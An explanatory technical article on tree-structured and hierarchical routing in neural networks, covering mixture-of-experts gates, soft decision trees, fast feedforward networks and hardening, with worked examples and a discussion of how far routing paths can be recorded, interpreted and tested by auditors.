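# Tree-structured and hierarchical routing in neural networks, and how readable its paths are

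## Routers, experts and branching paths

Tree-structured routing sends each piece of input through a short series of branching decisions to a small part of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and only that part is used. Most large language models that leave part of their weights idle instead have one component that compares all the available parts at once and keeps the best few. A tree also appeals to anyone who has to check what a model is doing, because its choices form a path that looks readable.

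### Inside one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, lists 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

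Each layer does two things. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. The feedforward block then works on each vector separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a long list of intermediate values, called neurons, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original width. Neither step overwrites the vector. As Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write it, the layer adds an update from each:

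new vector = old vector + attention update + feedforward update

So a choice inside one feedforward block can change the model's output only by changing the term that block adds, which later layers then use.

The feedforward block accounts for a large share of a transformer's computation at typical context lengths, according to *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight in the block to process every token. Much of that computation is unnecessary, because in very large networks only a small portion of the neurons helps to determine the output for any single input. *Fast Feedforward Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) starts from this observation.

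A mixture-of-experts model exploits this by replacing the one large block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adding a router (or gate) that decides which experts process each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes such models as decoupling total from active parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, a little under 4 per cent. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has about the same total and active size, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

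An expert is a block of weights that runs only for the tokens sent to it. The name can mislead, because nobody assigns an expert a subject. Researchers have to find out afterwards what its tokens have in common, if anything.

### Eight experts, chosen in two ways

Take a layer with eight experts, numbered 0 to 7, and one token with vector x. A flat gate holds one row of weights per expert. It multiplies each row by x and so produces eight scores, say:

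0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 1.9, −0.4, 2.6, 0.1, 1.3

If the layer uses one expert per token, it runs expert 5, which has the highest score. If it uses two, it runs experts 5 and 3 and adds their outputs, weighted in proportion to the exponentials of their scores, which are about 0.67 and 0.33 here after scaling to sum to 1. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for the Qwen3 models. Some other models compute the weights from all eight scores before dropping the low ones.

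A tree router gets to an expert differently. It has seven nodes: one at the root, two on the next level and four on the level below that. Each node holds one row of weights and produces one score, and the sign of the score picks the branch. Sedghi and colleagues state the rule compactly. Start at position 0; at each node, double the position, and add 1 if the score is zero or more. For the same token the decisions might run like this:

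| Decision | Score at the node | Digit | Position | Experts still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 | 2 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The path is 101, which is 5 in binary. The layer computed three node scores and left the other four nodes alone.

The code carries some information that the bare number 5 lacks under a flat gate, where the numbering is arbitrary and shuffling the experts together with their rows changes nothing. In the tree, experts 4 to 7 share a first digit because the root sent all their tokens the same way, and experts 4 and 5 share two decisions. The tree fixes this grouping, but the digits themselves are still a convention. Reversing the signs at the root and swapping its two halves changes every code in the layer but leaves the output unchanged.

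The routing structure also determines how much computation it takes to choose an expert. A flat gate over N experts computes N scores, while a balanced binary tree needs log₂ N decisions, rounded up. With eight experts, that is eight scores or three decisions; with 896, it is 896 scores or ten decisions. Belcak and Wattenhofer note that if expert size stays fixed, the flat gate's computation grows linearly with layer width, while the tree's grows logarithmically.

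How much this saves depends on the size of the experts. Based on the widths on the Kimi K3 model card, and assuming the usual three matrices per expert, scoring all 896 experts takes roughly 6 million multiplications per token in each layer, while running the sixteen selected experts takes about 530 million. Reducing the scoring work would therefore barely change the total. With thousands of tiny experts, scoring would be a much larger share of the computation. A single path also ends at a single expert, so a layer that combines several experts' outputs needs several trees side by side, each with its own decisions.

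### What an auditor may want from a path

Someone who has to check a model might mean any of three things by calling a routing path "readable". These are worth separating because a network's paths can be readable in one sense but not the others.

**Record.** The auditor can log the path a token took and replay it by sending the token through the same experts again. A tree makes this possible immediately. In the example, the log entry is three bits. With hard routing, where the token follows one branch at each node and skips the others, those bits fully identify which expert ran.

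But a flat gate's choices can be logged too, and engineers already do this for reasons unrelated to auditing. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through the training program. About 10 per cent of the routers selected different experts the second time, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The differences came from rounding, because a tiny numerical change can swap two experts that are nearly tied at the cut-off.

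Their remedy was to save the selection of experts when the model generates text and impose it during training. Others have since adopted the practice. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-generation program that writes an expert number for each token and layer into shared memory, and the training software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) can retrieve the selected experts along with the generated tokens. The log is manageable in size. For Kimi K3, it takes under two kilobytes per token to store sixteen ten-bit expert numbers for each of the 92 layers with experts.

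In trees too, a record of a token's path is trustworthy if it is made while the model runs, but much less so if it is reconstructed later. The same rounding can change the sign of a node score close to zero. If that happens at the root, the token enters the other half of the tree and passes through different nodes from there on.

**Meaning** requires that, for each decision, someone can write a description that predicts it on new tokens, such as "the first digit is 1 inside computer code". The description has to be tested on new tokens because anyone who looks at twenty passages for long enough will find a theme in them.

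*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) demonstrates the test on flat gates. One language model reads examples and describes when the router selects a given expert. A second model then reads unseen passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether any highlighted token fits the description. The F1 score combines the fraction of "yes" answers that were right with the fraction of true cases the second model found. A perfect score is 1, and the descriptions reached about 0.49 on the model gpt-oss-20b.

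How good that figure is depends on the mix of passages in the test. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive passages for every 85 negative ones, and at that ratio a judge who always answers "yes" scores 0.26. With equal numbers of each, the same judge scores 0.67. This matters when applying the test to trees. The root of a well-balanced tree sends about half of all tokens each way, so a description of its decision has to score well above 0.67 to be informative, while the baseline for a description of one leaf among many is far lower.

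A tree structure does not make a network's decisions meaningful by itself, though it came close in one setting. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) trained trees to classify images of handwritten digits. Each node applied its weights directly to the pixels, so the weights could be displayed as a picture. One node near the leaves had only 3s and 8s left to tell apart, and its picture showed the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. A node inside a transformer does the same arithmetic, but its input is thousands of unlabeled numbers computed by earlier layers. Training adjusts the node's weights to improve next-token prediction and does not favor boundaries that people can describe.

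A tree's choice of expert can be stated exactly with fewer inequalities than a flat gate's. For a token to reach leaf 101, its vector has to satisfy three linear inequalities, one per node. For a flat gate to pick expert 5 alone, that expert's score has to exceed each of the other seven, which takes seven inequalities. The gap widens quickly with more experts, and with 896 a flat gate needs 895 inequalities while a balanced binary tree needs at most ten. It seems plausible that a person would also find it easier to describe one boundary at a time. But this is a conjecture about what trained networks contain, and ten inequalities in a space of 7,168 dimensions may be no easier to put into words than 895.

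**Effect.** Changing the decision changes the output in the way the description implies. If the first digit marks computer code, forcing it to 0 in the middle of a program should make the model's predictions worse there, and a matching change in a recipe should not cause the same damage.

A description can accurately predict a node's decisions even when those decisions barely affect the output. If the two experts below a node have learned nearly the same function, the node may separate code from prose flawlessly, yet sending a token the other way would change almost nothing. A decision may also matter a great deal to the output while no one can find words that predict it. Herbst and colleagues make the first point about flat gates, where a high score for an expert's label does not prove that the expert has a causal effect. They also measured how much each expert contributed to a particular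 next word. This measure is informative, but it divides up an output the model has already produced, which is not the same as forcing a different choice. They recommend checking labels with counterfactual tests, including ablations (runs with a component switched off).

In a tree, the intervention is simply to flip one digit of the path, though the choice of digit affects what the experiment shows. Flipping the last digit of 101 sends the token to the neighbouring expert, 100, and leaves the earlier decisions intact. Flipping the first digit sends it to the other half of the tree, where two previously unused nodes choose among experts 0, 1, 2 and 3, so any change in the output also reflects their decisions. The nearest equivalent for a flat gate is to block expert 5 so that the runner-up, expert 3, replaces it. Both experiments take little compute, but their outcomes have to be measured because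 they cannot be inferred from the shape of the router.

The dispute over whether a tree is easier to audit than a flat gate is therefore about what the routing choices mean and what effect they have. The papers that introduced tree layers to transformers do little to resolve it. Belcak and Wattenhofer list interpretability as one possible use of the regions into which a tree divides its inputs, but their experiments measure classification accuracy and speed. Sedghi and colleagues call their design more interpretable in a statement on its wider impact, but they compare it with dense networks, which have no routing to read. Their experiments measure prediction quality, branch use and running time.

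### Where the designs come from

Branching routers are older than transformers. Michael Jordan and Robert Jacobs published the hierarchical mixture of experts in the early 1990s. *Dropout Regularization in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2018) describes it as a soft decision tree with gates at the nodes and experts at the leaves, in which an input takes every branch at once, each weighted by its probability. In 2012, the same two researchers and Olcay Taner Yıldız had let the tree grow during training instead of fixing its shape in advance. Frosst and Hinton built their 2017 tree mainly for explanation, and its leaves held fixed answers instead of experts. Belcak and Wattenhofer designed the fast feedforward network of 2023 for speed. They replaced the feedforward block with a tree, trained it with weighted branches, and followed a single branch at each node after training.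 In 2026, Sedghi and colleagues trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters with several such trees in each layer. Their trees have no separate experts at the leaves, because the nodes along the path both choose the route and produce the output.

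## Soft decision trees and the original hierarchical mixture of experts

A hard node, like the seven in the eight-expert example, uses only the sign of its score, so scores of 0.01 and 10 send the token the same way. A tree of hard nodes therefore takes little compute to run but is awkward to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it affects the output. At a hard node, changing the weights has no effect on the output until the score crosses zero, when the output jumps. A soft tree avoids this problem by taking both branches at every node and weighting them.

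### From a score to a weighted answer

A soft node multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the products, along with a constant called the bias. The total is the node's score. The sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The right branch gets probability p and the left branch gets 1 − p. A score of zero gives each branch a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.2 gives the right branch about 0.9. The sign of the score shows which branch is likelier, so always taking that branch turns a soft node into a hard one.

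The probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. For example, a small tree might have a score of −0.2 at the root, 0 at the left node and −2.2 at the right node.

| Leaf | Branch at the root | Branch at the next node | Leaf probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, 0.55 | left, 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B | left, 0.55 | right, 0.5 | 0.275 |
| C | right, 0.45 | left, 0.9 | 0.405 |
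| D | right, 0.45 | right, 0.1 | 0.045 |

The four probabilities sum to 1. The tree's output is the sum of the leaf outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

output = 0.275 × A + 0.275 × B + 0.405 × C + 0.045 × D

İrsoy and Alpaydın write the same calculation recursively. Each node blends the outputs of its two children, so the calculation runs from the leaves to the root.

In a soft decision tree, a small change in any weight changes the output a little, so gradient descent can work. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) write out the gradient for a tree with one node. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking a given branch, and to the difference between the two branches' outputs. A node therefore learns fastest when p is near 0.5 and the outputs differ widely,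 and it nearly stops learning when p is close to 0 or 1 or the outputs are the same.

Soft routing takes a lot of computation because it runs every leaf, and a tree of depth d has 2^d leaves. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026), which describes low-power hardware for predicting low blood sugar, avoids this by sampling. The hardware randomly chooses a branch at each node according to the routing probabilities, follows the choices to a single leaf, and repeats. The average over many such walks approaches the soft output, so more walks improve accuracy but take more computation.

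Soft routing also requires a log to contain more than the bits that identify a path. The token in the eight-expert example reached leaf 101 with scores of 0.8, −0.3 and 1.4. With soft nodes, that leaf would have a probability of 0.69 × 0.57 × 0.80, or about 0.32. Three bits would still identify the path, but about two thirds of the weight would be on other leaves.

### Jordan and Jacobs's hierarchy

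Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, built a tree of this kind with a linear model, called an expert, at each leaf. The paper was first an MIT memo, and *Neural Computation* published it the next year (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994). In their two-level version, a gate at the top divides the input among several branches, and each branch has its own gate that divides its share among experts.

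The gates use the softmax function: exponentiate each branch's score, then divide by the sum of the exponentials. Write g(i) for the weight that the top gate gives to branch i, and g(j|i) for the weight that the gate on branch i gives to its expert j. Then:

output = sum over i of g(i) × [ sum over j of g(j|i) × output of expert (i, j) ]

With two branches, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so the binary version of this model is exactly the soft tree above. Large weights give a gate a sharp boundary, where the output switches abruptly from one expert to another. As the weights shrink, the experts blend over a wider region, and if all the gate weights are zero, the hierarchy outputs a fixed average of its experts.

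An ordinary decision tree typically tests one input variable at each node, follows one branch, and fits each leaf only to the training examples that arrive there. Jordan and Jacobs objected to these hard splits because each one leaves fewer examples on either side, which makes the estimates at the leaves less stable. A soft split lets examples near a boundary influence the models on both sides of it. A soft tree also gives some weight to the right leaf even when the root gives more weight to the wrong branch, whereas an ordinary tree cannot correct a mistake at the root further down.

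Jordan and Jacobs trained the hierarchy with expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for problems where useful information is missing, in this case which expert should handle each training example. If each example were labeled with its expert, training would split into separate, easy problems, with each expert fitted to its own examples and each gate fitted to predict the labels. EM estimates the probabilities of the missing labels, uses them to fit the experts and gates, and repeats.

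**The expectation step** gives each expert a share of responsibility for each example. The share depends on the leaf probability and on how well the expert fits the correct answer:

responsibility = (leaf probability × fit) / (sum of the same product over all leaves)

"Fit" is the probability density that the expert's model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose the fits in the four-leaf tree are 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each fit by the probability of reaching its leaf gives 0.055, 0.0275, 0.324 and 0.0045. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.411, gives responsibilities of about 0.13, 0.07, 0.79 and 0.01. Before the answer is seen, the root gives the right branch a probability of 0.45. Afterwards, that branch has 0.80 of the responsibility, because it contains the expert with the highest fit.

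**The maximization step** refits the experts and gates to these shares. Each expert solves a regression that weights this example by the expert's responsibility for it, so the example strongly affects C's fit and barely affects D's. For this example, the root gate's target for the right branch is 0.80, and the right-hand gate's target for C is 0.99. The example has four times as much weight at the right-hand gate as at the left-hand one. No round of EM makes the training data less likely under the model, so the procedure climbs to a local optimum.

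Later soft trees mostly use gradient descent, but the same logic applies. In Jordan and Jacobs's gradient rule, each example changes a gate's weights in proportion to a branch's responsibility minus the probability the gate assigned to that branch. The gate therefore learns to send inputs to the branches whose experts already do well on them.

Jordan and Jacobs tested the model on a simulated robot arm with four joints. It had to predict the joints' four accelerations from twelve inputs, the position, velocity and torque of each joint. A binary hierarchy with 16 experts reached a relative error of 0.10 after 35 passes through the data, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. An ordinary neural network of similar size reached 0.09, but it took 5,500 passes, and five of its ten runs failed to reach a reasonable error. Ordinary decision trees had errors of 0.17 with one variable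 per split and 0.13 with weighted sums. Jordan and Jacobs warn against reading much into the small differences in error, since it is hard to match such different models for size. The difference in training speed is far too large to be explained by a mismatch in size.

They also tracked how the splits formed during training. At the start, most responsibilities at each node were near 0.5. After 29 passes, most were close to 0 or 1, and the upper nodes had tended to sharpen before the lower ones. This is an early example of splits hardening without any special pressure. The gates themselves were probably less decisive than these values suggest, because responsibilities take the correct answer into account and a gate has to route new inputs without it.

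### Frosst and Hinton's tree as a router

Frosst and Hinton kept the soft nodes but simplified the leaves. Each leaf gives the same class probabilities for every image, for example nearly all for "3" and a little for "8", so only the routing depends on the image. They called these leaves "bigots" because their output doesn't depend on the data.

Frosst and Hinton show the node weights as pictures. Ink on a pixel with a positive weight makes the right branch more likely, and ink on a pixel with a negative weight makes the left branch more likely. The node that separates 3s from 8s is easy to read partly because it is low in the tree, whereas nodes higher up must separate whole groups of digits with a single set of weights.

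A root can be readable too. Frosst and Hinton trained another tree to predict the winner from Connect Four positions. From the root's weights, they concluded that it separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the center. This reading is plausible, but they do not report testing how well it predicts the root's decisions on new positions.

A tree of depth 8 trained directly on the labels classified at most 94.45 per cent of test digits correctly. Distillation, which adds a neural network's predictions to the training targets, raised this to 96.76 per cent. The network itself classified 99.21 per cent correctly.

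İrsoy and Alpaydın pictured each node differently, by averaging the images that reach it, each weighted by the gate's output. In a digit tree with 2,047 nodes, neighbouring nodes had very similar averages. The averages varied more when training randomly removed left-hand subtrees, a form of dropout meant to prevent overfitting. A big soft tree can evidently contain many decisions that separate very little, so a reader who assigns a meaning to every decision will be inventing some of those meanings.

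Frosst and Hinton's paths are unusually informative because each leaf gives a fixed answer. When the leaves hold experts, as they did for Jordan and Jacobs and as they do in language models, the path identifies a function, and the answer still depends on the input. Liu, Ajirak and Djurić (2023), in *Gaussian Process-Gated Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, warn that with the ordinary training objective, experts at the leaves can become "jacks of all trades" that favor no class. They offer a second objective that encourages each expert to favor one class, and suggest it for people who care more about explanation than accuracy.

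### The greedy path and the best leaf

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways to get an answer from a trained soft tree. One can average all the leaves, use only the leaf with the highest probability, or start at the root and take the likelier branch each time. Hard routing follows this last route, called the greedy path.

In the four-leaf tree, the greedy path goes left at the root, where the left branch has probability 0.55 and the right has 0.45. The next node is tied, so the path ends at A or B, each with probability 0.275. The most probable leaf is C, on the right, at 0.405. The greedy path misses it because the left half's slightly larger total is split evenly between two leaves, while nearly all of the right half's is in C.

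The three methods can also give different answers. If A, B and D stand for "3" and C stands for "8", the average gives "3" a probability of 0.595 and the greedy path also leads to "3", but the most probable leaf is C, which stands for "8". If B stands for "8" as well, the average gives "8" a probability of 0.68, and the greedy answer depends on how the program breaks a tie.

Frosst and Hinton took each prediction from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate on their test digits, but explaining the average requires including every node in the tree, which is 255 at depth 8. Explaining one leaf's prediction requires only the eight nodes on its path.

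Even so, the eight nodes do not fully explain why that leaf was the most probable. In the small example, C is the most probable leaf only because the left-hand node, which is not on C's path, splits evenly. If that node split 0.8 to 0.2, leaf A would have a probability of 0.44 and would be more probable than C, with no change on C's path. The nodes on the greedy path, by contrast, fully determine where it ends. That is a good reason for an auditor to prefer it, provided the model really computes its output that way.

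If the model keeps averaging over its leaves, neither the greedy path nor the path to the most probable leaf accounts for the output. In the example, the greedy leaf supplies 27.5 per cent of the weight and the most probable leaf 40.5 per cent. A simple check of how serious this is is whether any leaf has a probability above one half. If one does, it must be the most probable leaf, and the greedy path must lead to it because every branch on the way also has a probability above one half. This condition is hard to meet in a deep tree. Eight decisions at 0.9 each give the leaf a probability of only 0.43, and each decision would need to be about 0.92 for the leaf to reach one half. If the leaves hold experts, the remaining weight still alters the output vector even when one leaf dominates.

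### What is lost in making a soft tree hard

The obvious way to make a single path produce the output is to train the tree with soft routing and then run it with hard routing. How much performance drops depends heavily on what else changes in the conversion.

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, isolate the effect of converting soft trees to hard ones. Before turning to bridge maintenance, they trained soft trees with 63 nodes to sort two-dimensional points into four classes. They then replaced each sigmoid with a hard split, keeping all the node's weights, and each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class. Test accuracy fell from 90.35 to 83.10 per cent.

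Moayyedi and Yang almost eliminated the loss in accuracy from converting the soft tree to a hard one by changing the training. They divided every score by a number called the temperature, which makes the sigmoid steeper when it is below 1. They lowered the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 during training, a procedure called annealing. The resulting tree scored 91.85 per cent soft and 91.80 per cent hard, a difference of one test point out of 2,000. Keeping the temperature at 0.01 throughout worked badly, with 77.55 per cent even before the conversion, because the steep sigmoid gives unstable gradients.

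Other work also finds that following only the likelier branch barely affects performance when the nodes are nearly certain. *ResOT* (2020), which uses trees to classify brain signals, reports no loss from doing this and finds that the nodes were already routing samples with very little uncertainty. In *Adaptive Neural Trees* (2018), where small neural networks transform the data as it moves down the tree, classification error differed by at most 0.06 percentage points between using one path and using all paths.

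Annealing soft decisions into hard ones can still reduce accuracy. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) reports a significant drop from doing so, and *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) cites earlier findings of "severe inaccuracies" after hardening. Moayyedi and Yang's near-perfect result shows that the loss can be avoided, but it comes from a synthetic problem with two inputs, so it is weaker evidence of how often the loss will be avoided.

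The most alarming figures come from reinforcement learning, where a tree chooses the actions in a simple game, but these experiments change the tree more drastically. In the method of Silva and colleagues, each node keeps only its largest weight, so that it compares a single input with a threshold, and each leaf keeps only one action. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (*CDT*, 2020) and Marton, Grams and colleagues (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024) applied the same kind of conversion to their own soft trees. Two games appear in all three papers, balancing a pole on a cart (where 500 is a perfect score) and landing a spacecraft. Higher rewards are better in both.

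| Experiment | Cart and pole, soft | Cart and pole, converted | Lander, soft | Lander, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 500 | 499.5 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Ding and colleagues (depths 3 and 7) | 500 | 42.5 | 194.2 | −233.4 |
| Marton and colleagues | 500 | 128 | −124 | −221 |

A perfect score on the cart-and-pole task drops to between 499.5 and 42.5. Part of the spread comes from how the trees were trained and selected. Silva and colleagues, for instance, report their best agents, while Ding and colleagues trained trees to copy another program's actions.

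The cart and pole also shows why discarding weights can do so much damage. Ding and colleagues quote a known rule for the game, which is to push right when three times the pole's angle plus the angle's rate of change is above zero. One soft node can express that rule exactly, but a node with a single input has to drop either the angle or the rate of change. In their own design, a first tree computes combinations of the inputs and a second tree uses them to make decisions. Converting both trees in the smallest version of this design reduced agreement with the program the trees were copying from 95.4 to 83.8 per cent, whereas an ordinary soft tree of depth 3 dropped from 94.5 to 50.0 per cent.

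These results are therefore poor evidence about tree routers in language models, which keep all their node weights when they switch to one path, as fast feedforward networks do. They are better evidence of what is lost by making each decision short enough to read.

Marton and colleagues found that part of this loss in performance comes from converting the tree after training. They trained hard, single-input trees from the start, computing gradients as if the rounding step were not there. On a pendulum swing-up task, these trees scored −323, close to the soft tree's −310, while the converted soft tree scored −1,343. On the cart and pole, the hard trees reached 500. On the lander, however, they scored −57, while an ordinary neural network scored 241. Because these trees need no conversion, the tree a person reads is the same one that was trained.

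Even a faithful tree may be arbitrary. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees several times on the same lander data and compared their weights. Two trained trees were on average 0.50 apart, compared with 0.92 for a trained tree and a random one, even though the trained trees performed similarly. An explanation based on a decision's path therefore applies to one particular tree, and retraining on the same data may produce another that behaves much the same but requires a different explanation.

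## Fast feedforward networks: from weighted branches to one path

A fast feedforward network trains as a soft tree, which weights every branch, but at inference it runs as a hard tree, which follows only one path. Belcak and Wattenhofer designed it to replace a transformer's feedforward block, so each leaf holds a small feedforward network instead of the linear model that Jordan and Jacobs used.

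### The 2023 algorithm

During training, the layer blends the outputs of all its leaves, like any soft tree. At inference, it follows the greedy path. At each node it goes right if p, the probability of the right branch, is at least one half, and it runs only the leaf it reaches. Belcak and Wattenhofer allow several neurons per node, but one was enough in all their experiments.

The savings come from the size of the leaves. If leaves of 32 neurons each replace a block of 3,072 neurons, the width in the language model BERT, Belcak and Wattenhofer advise a depth of at least log₂(3,072/32), or about 6.6, which rounds up to 7. A tree of that depth has 128 leaves with 4,096 neurons in total, plus 127 node neurons. Training runs all 4,223 neurons for every token. After training, each token uses only seven node neurons and the 32 neurons in one leaf, for a total of 39. The seven node neurons only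 determine the route and add nothing to the output.

If all the node weights were zero, the layer would be an ordinary dense block of 4,096 neurons, apart from a constant factor that the output weights can absorb. When the node weights are very large, nearly every token gets its output from a single leaf. Training has to bring the layer close to this second state before the model can safely skip the other 127 leaves.

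### Hardening

Belcak and Wattenhofer call this process hardening. A node hardens when its typical split goes from about 49/51 to about 3/97. This can happen without moving the boundary between left and right. For example, if training multiplies a node's weights and bias by 10, a score of 0.5 becomes 5 and p rises from 0.62 to 0.993, but no token changes sides. The greedy path stays the same, and only its share of the soft output grows.

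In networks with wide leaves and deep trees, hardening often happened without help. Where capacity was tighter, as with narrow leaves inside vision transformers, it stalled or went very slowly. For those cases Belcak and Wattenhofer add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + h × (sum of H(p) over all tokens in the batch and all nodes)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

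H is the entropy of the decision. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half, and the constant h sets the weight of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the slope of H with respect to the score is −score × p(1 − p), so the penalty pushes positive scores up and negative scores down, and has no effect on a score of exactly zero. The sum runs over every node for every token, so a node in the right half of the tree is penalized when its p is close to one half, even for tokens that the root will always send left.

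Rounding a decision did little harm once its entropy was below about 0.10. That is a split of roughly 98 to 2 if the entropy uses natural logarithms, or nearly 99 to 1 if it uses base 2. After eight decisions at 0.98, the final leaf has 0.85 of the weight. Any weight above one half guarantees that the greedy path leads to the most probable leaf.

Belcak and Wattenhofer monitor hardening through each node's average entropy over a batch, but an average can hide a minority of tokens with high entropy. With natural logarithms, a node could split 14 per cent of its tokens evenly, send each of the rest entirely down one branch, and still have an average entropy of 0.10. Anyone relying on the hard path would do better to look at the whole distribution of entropies.

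### One region per leaf

Once the decisions are hard, the tree divides the space of possible vectors into regions that don't overlap and leave no gaps, one for each leaf. With one neuron per node, each decision on the path gives the region at most one flat side, and the region is convex, meaning that if two vectors reach the same leaf, so does every vector on the straight line between them.

Tokens that a person would group together may fall in several regions, and one region may contain several kinds of token.

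Too many regions also make training harder, a problem Belcak and Wattenhofer call overfragmentation. If a batch of 4,096 tokens spreads evenly across 128 leaves, each leaf trains on 32 tokens. With 1,024 leaves, each trains on only four, which gives a noisy gradient. A leaf can also overfit its few tokens, because hard boundaries cut it off from its neighbors' examples. One remedy is to occasionally swap p and 1 − p at random nodes, so that leaves also train on some tokens from the other side of a boundary.

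### Nodes that route and compute

Later in 2023, the same two researchers dropped the separate leaf networks. *Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) describes UltraFastBERT, a version of BERT in which every position in the tree, from the root to the leaves, holds a single neuron of the same kind. They renamed it UltraSparseBERT when they published the work in 2024. Each neuron has input weights, which produce its score, and output weights, which form a vector that the layer can add to its output. The sign of the score determines which branch to follow, and its size determines how much of the vector to add.

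The language models that Sedghi and colleagues trained in 2026 use nearly the same layer. At each node a token visits, the layer computes

z = (input weights · x) + bias

and then moves to the next level by the rule from the eight-expert example: double the position, and add 1 if z is zero or more.

The layer's output adds up what all the visited nodes contribute:

y = output bias + sum over trees and over levels 0 to D of GELU(z) × (output weights)

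The nonlinear function, GELU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

Here is one token with vector x = (2, −1) in a single tree of depth 2, with the output bias set to zero:

| Level | Position | Input weights, bias | Score z | GELU(z) | Output weights | Added to the output | Digit |
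|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5), −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.841 | (1, 0) | (0.841, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1), 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.154 | (0, 2) | (0, −0.309) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 0), 0 | 2.0 | 1.954 | (−1, 1) | (−1.954, 1.954) | none |

The output is (−1.113, 1.646), and the path is 10, which is binary for 2. The leaf has no children, so its score doesn't select a branch, and two decisions produce three contributions to the output. In general, a tree of depth D uses D + 1 of its 2^(D+1) − 1 neurons. At depth 6 that is 7 of 127, which agrees with the sparsity of about 94 per cent that Sedghi and colleagues give.

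In this design, each digit gives the direction taken at a node and also indicates how active the node's neuron was. A 1 means that the neuron switched on and may have added a lot to the output. A 0 means that its activation stayed close to zero, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. In the example, the path shows that the root contributed strongly and the second node hardly at all.

Forcing the last digit to 1 makes the token end at position 3. If the neuron there has input weights (0, 1), no bias and output weights (1, 1), its score is −1 and it adds (−0.159, −0.159) to the output, which becomes (0.683, −0.467). The first two rows of the table stay the same. Forcing the first digit to 0 would replace both rows below the root's.

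UltraFastBERT numbers its nodes differently, which matters when comparing logs. It counts through the whole tree, so the children of node i are nodes 2i + 1 and 2i + 2. Node 5 is therefore position 2 on level 2, the leaf that this token reached. UltraFastBERT also sends a score of exactly zero to the left, while Sedghi and colleagues send it to the right.

### What a hard decision learns from

The simplified layer uses hard routing from the first training step, so it needs no hardening loss, and the path is always a complete list of the neurons that produced the tree's output. During training, the software may still compute every neuron and then set the unvisited ones to zero, which Sedghi and colleagues do because it suits existing hardware. This does not change the outputs or gradients.

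In a soft tree, training can shift a decision boundary because the other branch would have served a token better. Sedghi and colleagues' method loses this signal because it blocks the gradient at the branching step. A node's input weights change only because a different score would have made that node's own contribution more useful, and the neurons on the branch not taken don't affect the update.

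So the way each node splits the tokens is a by-product of the neuron's usefulness as an ordinary neuron. The nodes further down then adapt to whichever tokens reach them. The network can still predict well, and the split may even be easier for a reader to understand if the neuron switches on for a recognizable feature. But nothing in the training compares the two halves of the tree or tests whether the division between them is sensible.

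### Several trees at once

A single path uses very few neurons, so both papers allow several trees in one layer. Each tree routes every token independently, and the layer adds their outputs. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a range of shapes with roughly the same total number of neurons. The first three numerical columns below follow from their designs, and the last two show what each shape means for logging or changing paths.

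| Trees × depth | Neurons stored | Neurons used per token | Digits in the full path | Neurons replaced by flipping one root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 × 0 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0 | none |
| 512 × 2 | 3,584 | 1,536 | 1,024 | 2 of 1,536 |
| 64 × 5 | 4,032 | 384 | 320 | 5 of 384 |
| 8 × 8 | 4,088 | 72 | 64 | 8 of 72 |
| 1 × 11 | 4,095 | 12 | 11 | 11 of 12 |

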